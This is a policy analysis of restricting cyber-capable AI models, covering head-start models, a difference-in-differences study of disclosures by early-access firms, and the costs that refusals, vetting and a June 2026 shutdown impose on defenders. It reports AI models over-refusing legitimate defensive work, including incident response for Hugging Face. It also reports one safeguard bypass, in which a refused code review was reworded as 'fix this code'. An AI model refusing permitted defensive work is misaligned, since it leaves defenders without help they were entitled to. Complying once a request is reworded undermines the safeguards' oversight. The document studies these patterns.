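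This is why the defender's losses in the game depend more on the gap between the two sides' models than on the level they share. When Landolt and colleagues upgraded both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's expected losses fell only from 13.8 to 13.2 units, where one unit is the damage from a week of attacks on users who all lack the patch. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had Opus 4.6, expected losses fell to 9.5 units.

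The attacker's lead grows because of one estimate, that the chance of writing an exploit nearly doubles. If that chance had risen by about 30%, as the chances of writing and testing a patch did, a public release would have left the attacker's lead at about a week and a half. A model that improved repairs more than exploits could shrink the lead, so releasing it to both sides could help the defender.

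No one has measured these weekly chances. Landolt and colleagues got them from a panel of five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by the language model GPT-5.1. The panel estimated the weekly rates from benchmark results and developers' reports on each model. This is a weak basis for precise figures, because a benchmark measures how often a model completes a task under test conditions, which is very different from how often a software team finishes a step in a given week.

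The panel estimated that an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 29% chance per week of turning a released patch into an exploit, which means an exploit would take more than three weeks on average. This rate looks too low, because in Anthropic's tests with Firefox the same model built exploits for eight of 18 fixes in about 12 hours. Landolt and colleagues found that this rate has little effect on their results, but the discrepancy suggests the panel's other rates could be far off too.

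In a test of the conclusion using random values drawn around the panel's averages, a head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the model. The spread of these values reflects only how much the five simulated experts disagreed. Since one language model played all five, the experts may share the same mistakes, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks with two flaws and a median of 12 weeks with one. Both lengths depend on how much the laboratory loses for each week of delay, and a larger loss shortens the best head start. Landolt and colleagues had no data on that loss, so they set it at 0.05 units a week, a value chosen because it produces a head start of intermediate length. The 24-week result therefore illustrates the calculation and shouldn't guide an actual release.

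### How long a head start should last

The three models differ most in what attackers can do during the restriction.

| Model | What is withheld | What attackers can do meanwhile | Who must finish in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora, Telang and Xu | The details of one flaw | Find the flaw themselves | One vendor |
| Commey | A model whose weights could be published | Obtain a substitute at a random time | Selected defenders |
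| Landolt and colleagues | A new model | Use only the previous model | One defender |

Landolt and colleagues overstate the value of long head starts because they assume the attacker can't obtain a substitute model. If an equally good open-weight model appears after five months, the last two weeks of a 24-week head start no longer keep the attacker behind. Commey includes substitutes but still finds that the best head start in the main example is 1.72 years. This is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation.

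The measured lag gives a better upper limit on how long to withhold a model. Against attackers who can run or rent open-weight models, a head start loses most of its value after about four to seven months. The best withholding period may be shorter if approved defenders finish early or if many excluded defenders could use the model well. It could be longer if the open-weight substitute is too expensive for most criminals, or if it matches the withheld model in simulated attacks but finds fewer new flaws. AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 covers only simulated attacks, so it doesn't show whether the two models are equally good at finding new flaws.

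Once an equally good open-weight model is available, continuing to withhold the old one has little effect, because attackers and most excluded defenders can use the substitute. But by then the developer usually has a stronger model. If Moonshot AI's weights appeared after 9 November, Anthropic had already moved to Mythos 5.2 by the time they matched Mythos 5. Approved defenders can therefore stay several months ahead of attackers and excluded defenders for as long as the developer keeps improving its models.

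### The data that would decide

Immediate release makes most sense if the attackers who matter already have a comparable model, excluded defenders do not, and release would create few new attackers. Giving approved defenders a head start is better if they can protect much of the exposed software before a comparable model becomes available elsewhere. Continued restriction is harder to justify, because it requires both that comparable models be slow to arrive and that easy access would let many people attack who otherwise could not.

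The most useful missing figure is the time from access to an installed fix for each approved organisation. Developers could collect it as a condition of access. It would show whether a typical participant belongs in the first or the last row of the table on head starts. For excluded defenders, someone would have to record when each first had a usable substitute. Commey lists both among six unmeasured quantities, along with the number of people who would become attackers only if public access were easy.

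The release of GLM-5.3's weights in August gives the first evidence about those new attackers. In October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) called GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model at the level of Mythos Preview. Earlier that month, Lambert had seen little sign of greater harm and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been downloadable in April. After a wave of critical disclosures later in October, Lambert still largely held this view, but less confidently.

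The evidence for that view is thin. Barry's index puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview, so its release may not show what happens when a model as capable as Mythos Preview becomes available. By August, defenders had also had more than four months to repair flaws, so a quiet September could mean either that the model was never very dangerous or that the head start worked. A rise in disclosures would not necessarily mean a rise in attacks, because defenders can also download GLM-5.3 and use it to find flaws.

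Researchers could help separate these explanations by comparing software that Glasswing partners had scanned before August with similar software they had not. If the head start worked, attacks using previously unknown flaws should have risen less in the scanned software after the weights came out. If attacks rose little in either group, open access to a model of this strength would look less dangerous than Anthropic feared in April.

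## What changed for the firms that got early access in 2026

From April 2026, the firms in Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview and most other firms could not. Comparing the two groups comes closest to directly measuring how much a withheld model helps defenders.

### The surge in published flaws

Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs published by 21 large technology companies and open-source projects. It reported about 1,500 for June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview was announced. Epoch AI (2026) later revised June's count to 1,550 and the old record from 440 to 490, because organisations keep amending their severity ratings. With these revisions, June's count was just over three times the old record, and July's, at about 2,500, was five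 times the old record.

The growth continued into the autumn. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) covers every organisation that issues CVEs and shows 2,926 flaws of high or critical severity in March, 5,421 in July, 8,492 in October and 7,995 in November. In mid-2026, forecasters at FIRST, an association of security response teams, expected about 66,000 CVEs of all severities for the year, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The total passed that number in September and reached 106,000 by the end of November.

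These counts alone are weak evidence about Mythos Preview, because disclosures also rose outside the group of launch partners. Garrity (2026) found in *The First CVE Wave* that by mid-May disclosures were up 132% on the year at the computer maker HPE and 114% at F5, which makes network equipment. Disclosures through GitHub, which issues CVEs for many open-source projects, were up 476%, and no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of them, which suggests that many people were searching with public models.

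The rise also began before the launch partners had the model. Poleg (2026), in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, counted flaws from twenty vendors and found the monthly totals already climbing in February. Finally, a count can jump when an organisation changes what it reports. Linux began issuing its own CVEs in February 2024 and assigned them to thousands of routine bug fixes.

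### Comparing firms with and without the model

Mosk compares the growth in disclosures at the Glasswing firms with the growth at firms that could not get the model, a method called difference-in-differences. The average Glasswing firm published 29 flaws a month in the six months before the launch and 116 a month once it had access, four times as many. Over the same period, the total for Chinese firms grew from 157 a month to 193, or 1.2 times. If the Glasswing firms' disclosures would have grown at the Chinese rate without the model, access multiplied them by about 3.2.

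Subtracting the comparison group's growth removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally. Comparing growth also removes lasting differences between the groups, such as size. The method fails if something other than the model made one group grow faster.

The 13 treated firms are IBM, which joined in May, and the 12 launch partners, which include Anthropic. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. They make similar products, and Anthropic's terms barred them from its models throughout. Another group, of 26 large non-Chinese firms such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, is more like the Glasswing firms. Some of the 26 may have gained access in the June expansion, so comparisons with them stop in May.

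Mosk's main estimate is that access raised disclosures by 119%, or about 36 extra flaws per firm per month. The simple calculation gives a higher figure because disclosures grew most at the largest firms, and the main estimate counts every firm equally. Microsoft went from about 100 flaws a month before the launch to 592 between June and September, and Google from 70 to 671. A version that gives more weight to firms with many flaws puts the increase at 211%, which better describes the total number of flaws but is less representative of a typical firm. Only 13 firms in the study got access, so the 95% range for the main estimate is wide, from about 40% to 240%.

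An event study, which repeats the comparison for each month, shows when the groups diverged. Relative to February, the Glasswing firms' disclosures were 43% higher in the month before official access, when the launch partners were already using the model. They were 27% and 68% higher in the next two months, and between 62% and 189% higher after that. The differences in the months before February were not statistically significant, although in one of those months the Glasswing firms' disclosures were 38% below their February level. That may be chance, or it could be the start of a rise unrelated to Mythos Preview.

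Mosk also ran a placebo test that used April 2025 as the launch date. A sound method should show no effect for that date, and the estimated change was −3%, indistinguishable from zero. The table converts the main results into percentages.

| Version of the comparison | Effect on Glasswing firms' disclosures |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, against all Chinese firms | +119% |
| Firms with many flaws count for more | +211% |
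| Against the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms only | about +90% |
| Leaving out Google | +100% |
| Allowing for a steady upward trend at Glasswing firms | +99% |
| Allowing for a separate rise from February, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out | +63% |
| Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May | +40% |
| Placebo launch in April 2025 | −3% |

The Opus 4.6 row is the most relevant to the value lost by withholding. Chinese firms could use none of Anthropic's models, so the 119% includes any contribution from the public ones. A defender who is refused Mythos Preview but can still use Opus 4.6 is closer to the 63% case. When large firms count for more, this adjustment lowers the estimate only from 211% to 182%.

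The 40% estimate is probably too low. It covers only April and May, and many flaws found in April would have become public after the comparison ended, under either the usual 90-day disclosure deadline or Anthropic's stated wait of about 45 days after a patch. Anthropic also did not name the other organisations that got access alongside the launch partners, so some of the 26 firms may have had the model all along.

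### What else could explain the growth

Anthropic did not choose its partners at random, and the large firms it picked were also well placed to adopt other AI tools. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a harness that the Chrome team built around Gemini in early 2026 and later extended to other models. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. It does not break that total down by model. Garrity notes that Microsoft has its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, and that Palo Alto Networks used Mythos, Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the same search.

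The estimate therefore measures access to Mythos Preview together with any other tool that the Glasswing firms took up faster than the comparison firms. Leaving out Google still gives a doubling, so no single company's harness accounts for the result. Oracle is harder to interpret because it was not a launch partner, yet its disclosures rose from 28 a month before the launch to 67 in April and May and 719 from June to September. Anthropic has not published the names that would show whether Oracle joined in June. If it did, the increase fits the pattern; if not, other tools can produce an even larger jump.

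Chinese disclosure rules could also distort the comparison. Since September 2021, Chinese vendors have had to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and researchers have not been allowed to publish details before a fix exists. Because the method compares changes, the rules would not distort the result if they stayed constant. But if they were tightened after April 2026, the Glasswing firms' growth would look larger than it was.

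Mosk looked for signs of a tightening and found none. After the launch, CVEs that Chinese vendors issued themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month, and those from independent issuers rose from 99 to 123. More independent researchers also received credit for flaws in Chinese products. These data would not show flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database. VulDB, the largest independent issuer for Chinese products, also issued 172 CVEs for them in April but only 85, 34 and 18 in the next three months. That dip probably exaggerated the Glasswing firms' relative gain until VulDB's numbers recovered in August.

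### Which flaws the firms published and who found them

Mosk repeated the estimate for several kinds of flaw, and it rose most for the most damaging kind. This matters because a doubling would mean little if the extra flaws were trivial.

| Kind of flaw | Monthly average per Glasswing firm before access | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2 | 119% |
| High impact (potential damage above the median) | 14.5 | 151% |
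| Usable over a network without an account or the victim's help | 4.9 | 111% |
| Present in many product versions | 19.1 | 79% |
| Memory errors | 8.4 | 90% |
| Complex flaws that no automatic test can confirm | 15.5 | 105% |

A typical Glasswing firm published about 23 additional high-impact flaws a month. Complex flaws, such as missing permission checks, rose at least as much as memory errors, so Sistany's warning about hard-to-repair flaws also applies to flaws found with AI.

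The firms were publishing more than an old backlog. Vendors usually reserve a CVE number when they accept or confirm a report, and the median wait from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22. The number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change. A vendor can reserve a number late, so the short wait doesn't show when it found the flaw, but a release of old reports would have lengthened the waits.

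A bigger complication is that outside researchers, most of whom had no access to Mythos Preview, account for about 40% of the rise in published findings. For the average firm, their findings rose from 18 a month to 54. The firm's own team went from 4 a month to 32, which is about a third of the rise and the best evidence that the firms' own searching improved. The finders of the rest are unknown, but some are probably internal, which would bring the teams' share to about 40% too.

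Most of the increase in flaws found by outsiders came from people who had not been credited with one in 2024. The comparison with Chinese firms removes these newcomers' contribution only if newcomers became equally interested in Chinese products, and they were probably drawn more to famous American products whose makers pay for reports. The 28 additional flaws a month found by each firm's own team may therefore be a safer starting point for N, the number of extra flaws that the model finds, than the 36 in the main estimate, although those teams also used other AI tools.

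### Whether repairs slowed down

Mosk found that Glasswing vendors took no longer than before to fix reported flaws, relative to other vendors, despite twice as many flaws. The test used 658 reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and records when it did so. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. These vendors were already slow, having fixed only 28% of such reports within 90 days. Linux distributions, which pass fixes on to users, still took a median of one day after publication to fix flaws in Glasswing products.

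The vendor test includes only flaws that a vendor has fixed, so a report still waiting in a queue does not count against anyone. That queue may be long, since Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, or 2,800 in six months. By May, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds by October.

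The totals are not directly comparable, because the larger one covers the whole programme and may include flaws in internal systems, which usually get no CVE. But the difference is large enough that limited repair capacity may have reduced disclosures. In that case, the 119% understates how much the model improved discovery, but the benefit so far is limited to the flaws the firms have fixed.

### Where the outside researchers went

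Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who had been credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than expected, judging by researchers with no such history. They also reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and they were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month. They therefore seem to have moved to software where they did not have to compete with a vendor's own AI.

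This is compatible with the threefold rise in outside reports to Glasswing firms, because the people who moved away were established specialists and most of the new reports came from newcomers. The specialists faced competition in finding flaws. In Chrome 149, for example, outsiders reported only 10 of the roughly 90 high-severity flaws, according to SecurityWeek.

The effect on other firms' security is small. The 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on Glasswing code each reported about one fewer flaw there every two years. Together, they reported roughly 40 fewer flaws a month in Glasswing code and 30 more elsewhere, compared with the 470 extra that the Glasswing firms published.

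Mythos Preview may not have caused all of the movement. These researchers' reports to Glasswing firms were already gradually declining in 2025, relative to other researchers' reports. By March 2026, before the official launch, Google had received more Chrome bug reports than in all of 2025, and it changed its reward programme to favour findings that its own tools miss. That change would have led some researchers to go elsewhere even if Google had never had Mythos Preview.

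### Fewer attacks or more flaws to divide by

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The share that attackers were already exploiting on the day of publication fell by about 70%.

The Chinese comparison is weak here because investigators notice attacks on Chinese products late. The median delay between publication and the first evidence of an attack is 175 days for Chinese products and zero days for Glasswing firms' products. Mosk therefore repeated the test with the 26 large non-Chinese firms. The share exploited within three months fell by 1.2 percentage points from 1.9%, again about two thirds, but the one-month decline was no longer statistically significant.

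The share may fall because defenders fixed flaws before attackers reached them, or because defenders published many additional flaws that no attacker was interested in, which raises the total without changing the number of attacks. Withholding the model would lose a great deal of defensive value if it prevented two thirds of these attacks, but if it only raised the total, the figures are no evidence that it prevented any.

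The share of flaws that attackers exploited probably fell because the firms published more flaws. Attackers used about 6.5 of each month's newly published Glasswing flaws within three months, both before and after the launch. The firms published about 343 flaws a month before the launch, so the share was 1.9%. They published about 675 a month in April and May, so the same 6.5 made up 1.0%. The estimated fall was somewhat bigger than this halving, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

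The same arithmetic applies to Microsoft's later releases. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026) reported 622 flaws, of which two, or 0.3%, were already exploited. Two exploited flaws would have been 2% of Microsoft's total in a typical month before the launch. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026* (Marinho, 2026) reported 418 flaws, of which one was already exploited.

The zero-day share also falls when models find more of the flaws. Vendors often learn of a zero-day because somebody detects an attack, while a model that scans code mostly finds flaws that nobody is exploiting, so adding a thousand of those to the list lowers the share almost automatically. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, with known attacks on only two, or 0.5%.

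The case that attacks were prevented rests partly on how dangerous the extra flaws looked. FIRST publishes a daily score for how likely attackers are to use each CVE in the next 30 days, and the average score of Glasswing flaws did not fall after the launch. Since there were twice as many flaws with the same average score, about twice as many should have been exploited, but that increase did not appear. Public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, so attackers had more material to use.

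This is reassuring about publishing flaws, since Rescorla feared that disclosing more of them would cause more attacks. It does not show that the attacks would have happened without the model. When a flaw is new, its score rests largely on what kind of error it is and on whether anyone has published an exploit for it, so a high score may mean only that the flaw resembles dangerous ones. Attackers may also already have enough usable flaws and ignore most new ones.

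Timing is a better reason not to rule out prevention. Attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch, and no search in April could prevent an attack that was already under way. Any benefit would appear later, as a fall in the number of zero-days. Mosk found no significant fall, but the Glasswing firms had only about four zero-days a month, and the comparison of counts covers only two months after the launch. About eight would be expected in that time, and chance alone could easily produce anything from 3 to 14, so the comparison would not have detected a fall by half.

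The estimate for all flaws exploited within three months is a 34% fall, but it is just as imprecise, with a 95% range from a 68% fall to a 38% rise. For the 13 firms together, that range is equivalent to between about four fewer and about two more exploited flaws a month.

Reports from later in the year show no obvious decline. Attackers had used six Chrome zero-days in 2026 by early September, according to The Next Web's *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw* (2026). In July the security firm Recorded Future listed 85 flaws that owners should patch urgently, 44% more than in June (Cyber Daily's *Exploit of high-impact vulnerabilities soared in July* (2026)). Microsoft accounted for 12% of them, or about ten. The August list had 73 flaws, and Microsoft accounted for about eight (Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026)). Such lists include flaws that vendors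 published years ago, so they are a poor test of what Mythos Preview prevented.

The larger total therefore better explains the falling share, so an estimate of prevented losses should not include the two-thirds decline. The number of prevented attacks remains unknown, and a year or more of zero-day counts would be much better evidence of it than the share is.

### What this implies for excluded firms

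The 27 best-known Chinese firms published an average of five flaws each a month before the launch. If Mythos Preview had helped them in the same proportion as it helped the typical Glasswing firm, each would have published about six more a month. A firm of the same size that could use Opus 4.6 would have missed about three a month by not having Mythos Preview. Both figures assume that the firm has enough staff to check and repair what the model finds, and the Glasswing firms were unusually well staffed for this.

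The data on attacks against the 13 firms are consistent with anything from no benefit yet to early access preventing about one exploited flaw per firm every three months. The upper figure would be lower for a smaller vendor with fewer flaws and fewer attackers.

These figures apply to companies that make software for others. A hospital or water company without the model mainly depends on its suppliers' fixes, and Mosk does not observe when anyone installs them. The delay before a fix is installed can be considerable, even for software that updates itself. Google needs one or two days to check a Chrome flaw, fix it and release the update, but the update takes effect only when the user restarts the browser, which many people put off.

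CVE counts also leave out flaws that never reach a customer. In May, Google's AI tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities in new Chrome code before release, and none of these would appear in the data as a benefit. The data would also omit repairs to a company's internal systems and the time staff save on checking reports.

Difference-in-differences cancels out any benefit that both groups share. When a Glasswing partner repairs an open-source library, a Chinese router that contains the library also becomes safer if the router's maker adopts the fix. The displaced researchers also reported more flaws in Chinese products, which narrowed the gap a little. Mosk's estimate therefore measures how much firms lose by being left out while others have the model. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from everyone, the excluded firms would have lost these shared repairs as well.

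## What refusals, vetting and a government shutdown cost defenders

Project Glasswing gave some firms the model and withheld it from others. By late 2026 most restrictions were partial. A defender could use a strong model but might have some requests blocked, have to wait for approval to do more, or lose access for a few weeks, as Anthropic's customers did in June. These losses affect different people and require different data to measure, so an analyst should estimate them separately.

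### Rating the value of a refused request

A refusal does defenders little harm if the request had no defensive use or if a weaker model can answer it just as well. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to rate requests before deciding which to refuse. Experts judge the technical content and ignore the stated purpose, because an attacker can always claim to be a defender. Models' refusals often depend on the stated purpose rather than the content. Three leading models refused a request to collect passwords from a company's cloud storage, then agreed to it when the introduction was changed.

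Two of the five ratings describe danger: how much of an attack the model would carry out, and how much harm that attack could do. Two others, defensive benefit and expected frequency, describe usefulness. Defensive benefit ranges from negligible to essential, depending on how many kinds of attack the answer would help stop. Expected frequency is how often legitimate users make such a request. The last rating, technical complexity, is the expertise the answer requires, from none to more than ten years' experience. It affects both danger and usefulness, because an expert answer helps unskilled criminals as well as understaffed hospitals.

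Asking a model to scan a private program for common flaws, for example, contributes little to an attack, and defenders do it often. If the user also asks for exploits for the flaws it finds, the contribution becomes "meaningful". If the user asks the model to find targets on the internet and run the exploits against them, the contribution reaches the top category. The strictest sample policy allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate.

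Expected frequency matters most for the total loss, because refusing routine code scans affects nearly every security team, while refusing an unusual request affects only a few people. But the frequency rating is the least reliable, because the experts based it on their own jobs. Linder and colleagues recommend using real traffic data instead. The ratings also leave out what other models can do, so an analyst still has to assess how well the next-best model would have answered.

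### Measured refusal rates

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refused 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which were legitimate.

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
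| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

The rates are high partly because Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. The three models also date from 2024, and their refusal rates varied widely, from 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3 to 10.2% for GPT-4o and 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often any late-2026 model refuses, but the pattern across tasks probably still holds, since defenders who study attacks have to use the same words as attackers.

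Students who said they were authorised were refused more often (21.8%) than those who did not (11.6%). They may have asked for riskier things, but the claim itself also seems to have made refusals more likely. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is an argument for vetting, in which the developer can check the account holder's identity, because a model cannot verify a claim made in a request.

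Defenders rarely lose the full value of a refused request. If a team makes 100 requests to assess vulnerabilities, the model refuses 23, and a fallback model handles half of those equally well, the team loses the benefit of about 11. A person can also reword a refused request or do the work by hand, but an AI agent working alone may skip the step, and its owner may not notice.

### What Claude Fable 5 blocks

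After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models cannot easily find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
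| Benign | Fixing known flaws, responding to incidents, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The second row covers almost exactly the flaws counted by N in the formula, which are those that the strongest model finds and the next-best one misses. If the classifiers work as intended, the public can't use Fable 5 to find any of those flaws, even if the classifiers interrupt few sessions. Blocks in the third row are more common and more irritating, but they should reduce defensive value less, because Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 4.8, which can find many of the same flaws.

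Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block more harmless requests than in any earlier launch. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), published the day after the release, quoted a researcher who said Fable rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post." People who have trouble are more likely to complain than people who don't, so such reports show that Fable blocked harmless requests but can't be used to estimate how often.

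Mistaken refusals do the most harm during an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic lists incident response as benign, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team had to submit large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not distinguish these submissions from an attacker's. The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and finished in hours what would usually take days.

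Hugging Face lost only the time it took to change models, but hosting open-weight models is its business. If a hospital with no experience running such models needed three days to do by hand what a model could do in six hours, the intruder would have almost three more days to use stolen passwords. A count of undiscovered flaws would not include this loss.

### Who passes vetting and how long it takes

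Anthropic lets approved users do some of the work that its public safeguards block. Until October, its programme had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. The programme now also covers Mythos and has three tiers, which differ in what they permit and how much proof they require.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
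| Defense Access | Checking flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | 2 days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | 2 weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individual maintainers can get the first tier with a paid account, a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. On the cheapest paid plan, they must buy extra credits to use Mythos. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects find and repair flaws. It planned to start with a few large grants, so a volunteer benefits only if one of those organisations picks their project.

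The second tier is harder for small security firms to join. An established firm needs one proof of standing, such as a recent credit for a CVE or a recognised testing accreditation. A firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show recent client work. A self-employed tester can't apply, and neither can a new firm with good staff but no record. Every organisation in this tier must also run background checks and let its testers work only on devices it controls.

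Hospitals and water companies usually need only the first tier, but they have to meet its security rules. Every seven days they must replace the keys their software uses to reach Claude, and from 15 December they can no longer use long-lived keys. Those with the weakest security may be the least able to comply. If a hospital pays an outside firm for protection, the firm needs to be approved instead, and it needs separate permission to use the model for clients. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into products that hospitals already use, so hospitals using those products would not have to apply.

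The published rules do not limit the first two tiers to US organisations. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the third tier, so a foreign grid operator that wants to run the most dangerous tests needs the cooperation of US officials.

OpenAI's equivalent is the two-level Daybreak system, and some firms use both companies' models. Escape, which sells automated security testing, joined OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's programme in the same month. A firm with both approvals can use one developer's models if the other refuses it or goes offline, but a firm that lacks the right certificates may fail both applications.

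For most approved defenders, the wait costs little. In the one-flaw example, a two-day wait costs about $27,000 on average and a two-week wait about $190,000. A defender who never gets approval and waits five and a half months for an equally good open-weight model loses $2.2 million, about 80 times as much as one who waits two days. The number of capable defenders who fail vetting or never apply therefore matters more than the speed of review. Anthropic and OpenAI would need to publish how many applications they receive and refuse from each kind of organisation for anyone to estimate that number.

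### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 even approved defenders lost access. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. President Trump approved the restrictions shortly afterwards.

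The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred every foreign national from both models, including citizens of allied countries and, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not check nationality, it shut both models down for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute and recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived.

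Anthropic's other models stayed online, so the public could use Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners could presumably fall back on Mythos Preview, although the statement did not mention it by name.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration, so defenders who had turned to OpenAI could not rely on getting its newest model either. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The US organisations that regained access on 26 June went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and other partners, including those abroad, went without it for at least 18 days.

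The models became available again with conditions. In a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on protocols for future models. He reserved the right to require a licence again.

### The government's case and the open letter

The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the most likely legal basis is a 2018 law that allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department often sends such letters about chip sales to China, but had never used one to bar foreigners everywhere, including those living in the US, from a product already on sale.

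Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that officials were worried about Chinese access to Mythos as well as about Amazon's findings. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable was in "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. These concerns make a reasonable case for the order. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a complete bypass would have given the public the abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. Nobody could be sure on 12 June how far Amazon's method would reach, and a pause, unlike an attack, could be reversed.

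The details of the report weaken that case. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist whom Anthropic asked for an opinion, described the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted. It refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its answers into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing code.

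Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. The report demonstrated one exploit, and all eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. On this evidence, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, so the shutdown prevented very few attacks through it. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but anyone with access to those models and the report could check it.

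Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Over 40 people had signed it by the first Sunday and nearly 150 within days, including security executives and well-known researchers. According to SC Media, the signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and argued that the bypass had only allowed ordinary code review. They also wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", as Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported.

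These two claims are in tension. If GPT-5.5 and Kimi could do the same security work as Fable 5, attackers gained little from the bypass, but defenders also lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable. Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could not search the whole Linux kernel for flaws anyway. The letter's argument is stronger for Mythos 5, which vetted defenders were using without those limits. But if the partners kept Mythos Preview, they lost only Mythos 5's improvement over it, which Epoch AI judged to be modest.

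Some of the harm to defenders continued after the shutdown. To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this kind of loss. Because it continues every day, it may exceed the loss from the 18-day shutdown.

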